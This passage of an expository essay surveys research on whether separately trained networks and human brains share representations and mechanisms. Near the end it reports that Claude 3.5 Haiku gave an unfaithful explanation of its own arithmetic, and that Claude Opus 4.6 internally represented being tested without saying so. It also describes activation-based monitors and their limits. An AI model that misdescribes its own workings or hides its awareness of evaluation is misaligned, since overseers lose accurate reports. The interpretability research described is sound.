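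A network can contain part of the mechanism even if it never generalizes. The study found regular relations between the waves in different layers of such networks. In networks with 0.40% accuracy, replacing the learned weights with ideal waves of the same frequencies and shifts raised accuracy to 95.8%.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) reports that differences in rounding error alone could change whether a tiny network generalized. These differences came from running the same training on another device or adding numbers in a different order. They had no detectable effect on the average success rate, so the overall outcome was predictable even though individual runs were not. This resembles, on a small scale, Gould's thought experiment of replaying evolution from a slightly different starting point.

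Language models show the same problem on a more practical task. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the initial weights of a small added layer and the order of the training examples. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", and accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Some copies had evidently relied much more than others on whether the two sentences contained the same words.

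Further training on the same material does not necessarily remove such differences. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) studied 20 pairs of networks with different training histories, giving both members of each pair the same additional training. After 10,000 updates, the networks averaged about 98.5% accuracy, but the members of a pair still disagreed on 2.7% of examples and had measurably different representations.

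Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that this is a general problem for AI safety. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data equally well, and some solve the task in different ways. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network that detects grass will do as well on them as one that detects cows, but it will miss a cow on a beach. Testing on more photographs of the same kind would not reveal the difference. They conclude that developers need to study what a network has learned internally as well as how well it performs.

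They also argue that learning may favour the wrong solution even when the data favour the right one. In a theory of Bayesian learning, the log of the odds of a simple solution U over a complex solution V, after n examples, is roughly

n(ℓ_V − ℓ_U) + (λ_V − λ_U) ln n

where ℓ is a solution's average loss and λ measures its complexity. Suppose that U's loss is 0.01 higher than V's but its λ is 5 lower. After 1,000 examples the total is −10 + 34.5 = 24.5, which strongly favours U, while after 10,000 it is −100 + 46 = −54, which strongly favours V. If the losses are equal, the first term disappears and the simpler solution always wins. Gradient descent does not follow this theory exactly, but experiments have found it a useful guide. Simplicity bias may therefore lead separately trained networks to agree on a solution that nobody wanted.

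### Measuring a match in activity

Most comparisons of larger networks measure representational similarity, which can miss a real match. A network often represents more features than it has units, so each unit responds to a mixture of features, and two networks may mix the same features differently. If a unit in one network responds to a single feature, and the most similar unit in the other responds equally to that feature and two unrelated ones, the correlation between the two units is only 1/√3, or about 0.58.

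Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, compared small networks that had to store 64 features in 8, 16 or 32 units. Networks trained from different random starts mixed the features differently. The team then used *sparse autoencoders*, additional networks that try to separate mixed features, and compared the separated features instead of the units. The match rose sharply for networks with 16 and 32 units but fell for those with 8, perhaps because the smallest networks had stored fewer of the same features. It also rose in the deep layers of image classifiers. These results are evidence only of shared representations, because the team did not test whether the networks used the features in the same way. Sparse autoencoders also add uncertainty, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the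 Inside*, list instability across random starts among the method's known problems.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar match between the representations of separately trained transformers. Copies of a two-layer transformer and of the small language model Pythia-70m learned the same features from different random starts, but the features pointed in different directions. Rotating one copy's activity aligned its features with the other's. The copies' weights did not match in the same way, so a tool that reads activity should transfer between copies more easily than one that reads weights.

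A high similarity score can be misleading too. CKA, a popular measure, compares two networks by how closely they agree on which inputs are similar to one another. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) applied it to language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864, while trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the architecture, and training made the models less alike. The trained models were most similar on hard problems, where their reasoning failed.

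Two networks can have similar activity without computing the same function. Braun and colleagues tested how well a weighted sum of one linear network's activity could predict another's. The accuracy of the prediction depended mainly on which type of solution each network had, and much less on whether the networks computed the same function.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed that neural networks are converging on one statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*. Part of their evidence was that language models' representations became more similar to those of vision models as the language models improved.

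They measured this similarity by comparing neighbours. Suppose that we have 1,024 photographs, each with a caption. For each photograph, we find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly. We then do the same for its caption in the language model. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

mKNN = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

where Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two lists for item i, n is 1,024 and k is 10. If an average of two neighbours out of ten match, the score is 0.2. Unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 1%.

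Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, lists three reasons Huh and colleagues gave for expecting convergence: training prefers simple solutions, larger models are more likely to share a solution, and few representations work for many tasks at once. The last is close to Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle.

The evidence has since weakened in one respect. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can score higher on some similarity measures by chance. CKA rises when models have more units relative to the number of test items, even if their activity is unrelated. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so the deeper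 models have more chances of a high score.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions, so that any remaining similarity was due to chance, and repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They then rescaled the real score s:

corrected score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

where τ is a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceed. If s is 0.4 and τ is 0.3, the corrected score is 0.14. The correction does for representations what C_hyper does for lists of genes.

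Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. With more capable language models, the paired representations increasingly matched in which items are close together, but not in how far apart they are. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker convergence the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the Umwelt hypothesis could also explain the remaining similarity.

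Two later studies question how much the correction rules out. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that correcting the best score over all layers can itself remove the upward trend in CKA, so the overall structure may still converge. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they use neighbours or the whole set. Different results from these measures therefore do not show that only local structure converges.

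Even a real increase in similarity need not mean that the models have become better. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, trained identical networks on separate noisy samples from the same source. They measured how well closeness in one network's representation predicted closeness in the other's. For simple linear networks, they showed that this depends only on a correlation ρ:

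ρ = S / (S + 1/(r − 1)) if r > 1

ρ = rS / (S + 1/(1 − r)) if r < 1

Here S is the strength of the signal relative to the noise, and r is the number of training examples divided by the number of input values. The table gives ρ for S = 1, along with the prediction error from the standard formula for such networks. A network that always answers zero would have an error of 1.

| Examples per input value (r) | Similarity (ρ) | Prediction error |
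| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Two networks trained at r = 2 predict about as badly as two trained at r = 0.1, but they are ten times as similar to each other. Raising r from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the networks more similar and their predictions worse. Similarity is low near r = 1 because each network then has just enough freedom to fit its own examples exactly, including the noise. Umar and Laio found the same mismatch between similarity and prediction quality in nonlinear networks and on real data.

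Some theoretical work supports convergence under strict conditions. Cifuentes studied models that predict how an environment will respond to actions. Without restrictions on the models, two that make the same predictions can have very different structures. But similar predictions guarantee similar structures if the models are linear and as small as possible, at least when the environment is simple enough for a finite model. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems also depend on the models having no unnecessary parts.

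### Shared circuits in language models

Researchers have to change parts of two networks and see whether the effects match to show that the networks share a mechanism. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark did this in 2025 for addition in the language models GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. All three represented numbers along a helix, which combines a line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and adding last digits is modular addition. For example, 27 + 35 ends in 2 because 7 + 5 = 2 modulo 10. When the researchers replaced parts of a model's activity with values calculated from the helix, the model often still added correctly.

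This is causal evidence that the three models use a similar representation of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark also concluded that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, but they did not work out how the models' layers combine two helices into a third. That gap matters because researchers dispute whether small networks ever learn the clock algorithm.

Researchers have compared complete circuits on another task, in which a model should continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". By intervening on the models, researchers had earlier found that GPT-2 Small and Medium complete such sentences with the same circuit, while Pythia models of many sizes share a different one. The two families therefore behave alike on this task through different mechanisms. Such comparisons are still rare. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how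 training produces a model's internal structure, notes that researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small usually do not know whether it exists in a copy trained from another random start.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, devised a test for whether two networks share a mechanism that works without describing either network's mechanism. They first identify the parts of each network that do not affect its performance on the task, then alter those parts to produce variants that should all work in the same way as the original. The test takes two variants of the first network and one of the second, and checks whether the first network's variants have representations closer to each other than to those of the second network's variant. They repeat this with the networks' roles reversed.

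If the two networks share a mechanism, the outsider should be closer about half the time. After n rounds of two comparisons each, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

where s is the number of comparisons in which a network's own variant was closer. With ten rounds, s = 10 gives a congruity of 1, s = 15 gives 0.5 and s = 20 gives 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried the method on a task with known solutions. The task was to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four that sorted the list and two that counted duplicates, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same solution had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between different sorting methods and only 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score also reflected how closely two solutions were related.

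On the sentences about John and Mary, average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families and 0.13 between them, which agrees with the earlier circuit studies. However, two of the smaller Pythia models matched a GPT-2 model better than expected, and Sun and Toneva could not say why.

The test combines both kinds of evidence by using interventions to make the variants and representational similarity to compare them. Researchers must have found the circuits, but they do not need to explain them. If they have overlooked a part that matters, altering it could change the mechanism, and the variants would no longer be a fair sample of how the original network works.

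## Whether models trained on human data work as humans do

Sun and Toneva could test for a shared mechanism because they could alter both networks. Researchers can rarely alter a person's brain, so most comparisons between people and models rely on recordings. Volunteers look at pictures in a brain scanner, a model processes the same pictures, and researchers measure how well the brain activity matches the model's activity.

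### Fitting a model to a brain

Many of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons, and records one slow signal from each. To compare a model with a voxel, researchers use a *fitted linear map*, which predicts the voxel's response as a weighted sum of the activity of the model's units. They choose the weights that best predict the responses to one set of pictures, then test the map on new ones.

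In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) reduced each model's activity to 5,919 numbers and fitted a formula with one weight per number, using responses to about 1,000 video clips. With more weights than clips, such a formula can fit almost any set of responses perfectly. They therefore penalised large weights and scored the formula only on clips they had not used to fit it.

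A good score on new clips shows that a weighted sum of the model's activity can extract information about whatever drives the voxel. It does not show that the model uses this information, or that it got it the way the brain does. Suppose a voxel responds to faces. One network might detect faces from the arrangement of the eyes and mouth, and another from the texture of skin. Both would predict the voxel well on ordinary photographs, and their predictions would differ only on unusual images, such as line drawings of faces.

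The map also goes only from model to brain, so it can leave out anything in the model that has no counterpart in the brain. A model could get a high score even if it did most of its computation in a way no brain does.

Representational similarity analysis compares a brain with a model without fitting weights. For each pair of clips, researchers measure how much the brain's responses differ, do the same for the model, and correlate the two lists. With 102 test clips, each list has 102 × 101 / 2 = 5,151 entries. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) works similarly. It is harder for a model to score well on these measures than with a fitted map, but they still compare what the two systems represent, not how they compute it.

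### Brain similarity in 630 models

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually large comparison of 630 models with fMRI recordings from four people who had each looked at thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the photographs, while the language models read human-written captions of them. The researchers interpreted the result as convergent evolution.

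The team divided the cortex, the brain's outer layer, into 180 regions. They used CKA to compare each region with the model's activity about three-quarters of the way through its layers. A model's overall score was its average for the nine best-matching regions, the top 5%.

| | Language models | Vision models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of models | 36 | 594 |
| Input | Captions | Photographs |
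| Measure of performance | Combined score on six tests of knowledge and reasoning | Accuracy at sorting photographs into 1,000 categories |
| Correlation between performance and brain similarity | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| The same, after controlling for model size | 0.54 | 0.31 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so performance accounts for about 79% of the variation in brain similarity among the language models and 28% among the vision models. The last row comes from a later presentation of the study, Shen, Zhao and colleagues' *Convergent Evolution across Modalities, Scales and Training Trajectories*. Larger models tend to perform better, and size might raise the similarity score by itself, as Gröger and colleagues showed it can for CKA. After controlling for size, performance accounts for about 29% of the remaining variation among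 the language models and 10% among the vision models.

The figure for language models is a less direct comparison than it seems, because the volunteers looked at pictures while the models read captions. A person who sees a dog catching a frisbee and a model that reads a caption about it both have to distinguish that scene from a plate of pasta. The match is good evidence that capable models represent the content of scenes somewhat as people do, but it reveals little about how either one processes a sentence.

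The correlation also treats the 36 language models as separate data points, although many belong to a few families, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma, and some are further-trained versions of others in the sample. Biologists correct for shared ancestry when comparing species, and the correction can matter a great deal, as it did for prestin and hearing.

Shen and colleagues also followed models through training. In the Pythia family of language models, brain similarity began to rise after 1% of training and levelled off at about 10%, when scores on two language tests had reached only about half of their final values. Earlier brain similarity helped predict later performance in nine of ten statistical tests, while earlier performance helped predict later brain similarity in only three of ten. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance.

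The same timing also fits a more modest explanation. The Pythia models made much of their progress after their overall similarity to the brain had stopped rising, and similarity in their middle layers fell. Perhaps networks first learn general associations that brains also represent, then improve in ways these recordings do not capture.

### Better vision models, worse models of the brain

In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that networks trained to recognise objects had units that responded to images much as neurons do in a monkey's inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. For several years, more accurate networks also predicted these neurons better. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (Linsley, 2023) reported that the trend had reversed.

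In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report that networks matched the neurons better as their accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, rose to about 70%, and worse as it rose further. The best networks at about 70% accuracy explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people at naming objects, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

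Researchers also compared the parts of an image that people and networks rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, players highlighted the regions they thought would help a network recognise an object. The researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's decision. The closest network captured about half of the variation in the players' maps. More accurate networks matched those maps less well and often relied on backgrounds, textures or watermarks.

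This does not necessarily contradict the positive correlation across Shen and colleagues' 594 vision models, because a correlation can be positive overall even if the trend reverses among the most accurate models. For example, if four networks had accuracies of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%, and brain similarities of 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.45, the correlation would be 0.83, even though the most accurate network was less brain-like than the second most accurate.

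That cannot be the whole explanation, because Shen and colleagues say that brain similarity kept rising as performance approached its ceiling. One team measured blood-flow signals from whichever regions of the human cortex matched best, while the other measured neurons in one area of monkeys' brains. For object recognition, the reversal seems the safer finding because it appeared both in neurons and in the parts of an image that people consider important.

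### A stricter test of brain similarity

Höfling and colleagues asked what it should take for a model to count as brain-like. They compared 47 vision models with fMRI recordings from ten people watching three-second videos. With a fitted linear map, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. The models that met this standard, however, had very different designs, training data and objectives.

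The team therefore looked at how each brain region relates to the others. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds mainly to simple features such as edges, so one person's V1 activity should predict another person's V1 activity well and predict activity in areas that respond to whole objects less well. Suppose it scores 1.0 for V1, 0.8 for a middle area and 0.3 for a high-level area. A model layer that scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 has the same pattern at a lower level. A layer that scores 0.6 for all three areas predicts V1 as well as the first layer does, but it does not resemble V1 because it also contains complex features that V1 lacks.

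These patterns were very similar from person to person. No model reproduced them as well as other people's brains did, and some of the models with the highest ordinary scores did poorly. The V-JEPA 2 family, which learns by predicting missing parts of videos, had the best overall scores but matched the patterns of most regions badly.

A model can fail this test and still have much in common with the brain, because its layers may divide up the work differently from brain regions. But the result shows that a high score on the usual test establishes little. Höfling and colleagues suggest that moderate scores may mostly reflect regularities that any system that learns from natural scenes will pick up, rather than a shared way of solving the task.

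### Images that fool networks

Adversarial images, such as the apple that a classifier labels a toaster, show more directly that networks and people rely on different cues. An attacker calculates how much each pixel value affects the score for the wrong label, then nudges every value in the helpful direction. If gᵢ is the effect of value i and no value may change by more than ε, the score rises by about

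ε Σ|gᵢ|

A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values. As with gradient steps, small changes to these values chosen to shift a model's output have far more effect than random changes of the same size. The effect is typically about √150,528, or 388, times as large if every value matters equally. The change to each value can therefore be too small to see.

Some of these invisible patterns are useful for classifying images. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues altered images to fool one classifier, relabelled them with the wrong answers it gave, and trained a new classifier on the result. To a person, nearly every label was wrong. The new classifier still did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the patterns must carry information about what an image shows. Training favours any cue that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it.

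Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found in 2018 that some adversarial images also caused more errors in people who saw them for less than a tenth of a second. With more time, people have little trouble with these images, so a classifier that matches human answers on ordinary photographs can stop matching them after small changes to the input.

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to bring an image classifier closer to human vision. Their classifier received each image at several resolutions at once, with added noise, and combined predictions from several of its layers. To fool it, a change to an image had to work at both coarse and fine scales. When they altered an image to make the classifier assign it to a different class, the changes often began to look like something from that class to people too.

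Later that year, Jie Zhang and colleagues showed that the noise and the method of combining predictions had made the classifier look more robust than it was, by hiding the gradients that attackers follow. Attacks designed to get around this overcame most of its resistance. The same classifier could therefore make human-looking errors under one attack and fail under another that would not fool a person, so a few human-like errors are weak evidence that the rest will be human-like.

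### Adding human constraints

Linsley and colleagues had more success by training networks on human data about the process of seeing. Their method, called *harmonization*, adds a second term to the loss:

L = L_labels + λD

Here D measures how much the network's map of important pixels differs from the map that people produced, and λ sets the weight of that difference in the loss. A network can no longer get the lowest loss by using a watermark to identify the object.

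Harmonized networks relied more on the parts of the image that humans use, because training rewarded this directly. They also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex better, and their sensitivity to adversarial changes became more human-like. The neural recordings were not used in training, so the match extended beyond what the added training term selected for.

Researchers do not know which other constraints would help. Among the less accurate networks, those with higher accuracy and more training data matched the neurons better. Among the more accurate ones, none of the design choices that Linsley and colleagues examined, including size, architecture and the variety of training data, explained the differences in how well they matched. Linsley and colleagues propose training networks on experience more like an infant's, with moving scenes that the network can act on,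 though earlier small-scale attempts had mixed results.

Human labels and captions record only what people concluded about an image, while the ClickMe maps also record something about how they reached that conclusion. This may be why a comparatively small amount of ClickMe data changed the networks' strategy.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Human text contains many descriptions of how people do things, including arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined whether Claude 3.5 Haiku follows those descriptions when it does arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

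The researchers trained a more readable substitute for parts of the model, built from 30 million *features*, each active for a limited range of inputs. They then traced which features influenced which others in producing an answer. Because the substitute is imperfect, they treated this map as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

For 36 + 59, the model worked along two paths at the same time:

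| Path | What it combines | What it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rough size | A number near 36 and a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the right answer. The path for the last digit does a kind of modular addition. It uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, as many people do, but no step carries a 1 from the units to the tens.

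When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. This explanation was wrong, because the same rough-size and last-digit features had been active when it produced the answer.

According to Lindsey and colleagues, the model's explanation of addition doesn't match its method because it learned the two in separate ways. Texts that explain addition usually describe carrying, so a model lowers its loss by describing carrying too. When the answer is "95", the loss depends only on the probability the model gives "95", and gradient descent can lower it with any circuit that raises that probability. The model can therefore learn to explain addition as people do without learning to add that way.

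The model uses this circuit for more than one type of question. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active when the model predicted the year in a citation of the journal *Polymer*. The year of a *Polymer* volume is 1959 plus the volume number, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, since 9 + 9 ends in 8.

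People also give false explanations of their own behaviour, so a false explanation does not by itself make a model unlike us. In a 1970s experiment, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair most often, about 40% of the time, but they explained their choices by the stockings' quality, and nobody mentioned position. People also have separate abilities for exact and approximate arithmetic. Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues found in 1999 that bilingual people who had practised exact sums in one language were slower at them in the other, but there was no such slowdown for approximate sums. The model's two paths may therefore be less unlike human arithmetic than they first appear, although this does not mean that people combine a rough estimate with a last digit to get an exact answer.

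The result also applies only to answers the model gives immediately. If a model writes out the school method line by line, each digit it writes becomes part of its input, and later steps can depend on it. The written procedure can then be part of how it gets the answer.

Other circuits in the same model followed steps that a person would recognise. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model first activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". The model also used a more direct association between Dallas and Austin. When writing rhyming couplets, it often activated features for a possible rhyme before starting the second line, and those features influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. Only some of the model's mechanisms, then, have intermediate steps that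 resemble human ones, and the quality of its answers does not show which.

### Emotions and characters

Anthropic later found internal representations of emotion concepts in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and concluded that it had "functional emotions". One could accept every measurement behind that conclusion and still doubt that the model has anything that works like a human emotion. A novelist has to represent a character's jealousy to write the character well, but need not be jealous. Different findings support different claims:

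| Finding | What it supports |
| --- | --- |
| Researchers can read an emotion from the model's activity | The activity contains information about that emotion |
| Changing that activity changes what the model writes | The model uses the information |
| The activity affects the rest of the system as the emotion does in people | The state has a human-like function |
| Similar parts and interactions produce those effects | The mechanism is human-like |

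Even the first of these needs a control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found areas of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had run many statistical tests without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues point out that common ways of interpreting networks can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A random network still passes on a scrambled version of its input, so a formula trained to detect fear in its activity might just learn to detect words like "afraid".

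One function of emotion in animals and people is to interpret a situation in context, such as treating a noise as a threat at night but not by day. Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, sees partial evidence of this function in Anthropic's findings on Claude. However, Claude's representation of each emotion was consistent and distinct, whereas the brain activity that accompanies a human emotion varies from one occasion to another.

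The other function is to reorganise what the whole system is doing. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and loses interest in food. Claude's emotion representations change its output, but Gross finds no comparable shift in attention, decision speed or motivation. The architecture limits decision speed, since a standard transformer does a fixed series of steps for each token and can decide faster only by writing fewer tokens before it answers.

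Researchers have found representations of character in a similar way. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activity that correspond to traits such as flattery. In outline, they calculated

v = (average activity when the model shows the trait) − (average activity when it does not)

Adding v to the model's activity strengthened the trait, and subtracting v weakened it. In January 2026, Christina Lu and colleagues applied a related method to 275 roles in three language models. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant made the model more likely to take on other identities. In models that had not yet been trained as assistants, the same direction promoted helpful human roles such as consultants and coaches.

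This suggests that developers build an assistant's character partly out of human characters that the model learned to imitate. It is also causal evidence that such representations affect behaviour, including behaviour that people would describe in terms of values. It does not show that a model holds a value as a person does, which is the central question in the dispute over AI motives. Showing that would require evidence about what the value competes with and how it guides choices in new situations.

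One recent comparison concerns conscious access. People can describe and deliberately control some of what happens in their brains, such as a mental image, but not most of it, such as how they adjust their posture. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports a similar division in Claude. A small set of activity patterns, each linked to a word, represents concepts that Claude can report and can bring to mind on request, even when it does not write them down. Claude is less able to report its other representations. This division emerged in training rather than by design.

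The resemblance is in function, while the mechanisms differ. In leading accounts of conscious access in people, signals circulate between distant brain areas and sustain one another, whereas a transformer passes activity forward through its layers once for each token. The finding may also help explain how models describe their own arithmetic. If the features that add 36 and 59 lie outside the reportable set, a model asked about its method has little to draw on except what people usually say. Human descriptions are incomplete too, because people can write down only the parts of their thinking that they can report.

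### How much inspection can settle now

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method also took the model's attention patterns as given, so it did not explain why the model moved information from one word to another.

Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts, but this had proved difficult. Jack Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the year to December 2026 the team shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change in December 2025 (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey is also concerned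 that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which makes their written reasoning a poorer guide to how they work.

Translating a model's activity into text has proved more practical. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns a pattern of activity into a description, a second turns the description back into activity, and training rewards the pair for recovering the original pattern. The method revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 represented that it was being tested without this appearing in its output, and other methods supported the finding.

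These descriptions are a poor test of whether a model works as people do. Training rewards them for allowing the second model to rebuild the activity, and does not directly reward them for being faithful. The model that writes them also starts as a copy of the one under study, so it has learned to describe minds from human text. It would probably describe a nonhuman process in human terms, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition.

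Some evidence suggests that the individual units of a network are easier to interpret than researchers had thought. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what single units add to a model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a unit added two unrelated concepts at once. Facts were spread across many units, but those units generally represented related concepts. Interpretable units would make it easier to learn how a model does a task, though researchers would still have to trace how the units interact.

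For now, researchers can inspect a model to answer narrow questions, such as whether it skips the carrying step in a particular sum, or whether it identifies Texas as an intermediate step when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They cannot yet measure how much of a model's processing is human-like. Better tools for inspecting models would not be enough, because nobody can trace 36 + 59 through a person's neurons in comparable detail. For most abilities, there is no known human circuit to compare with the model's.
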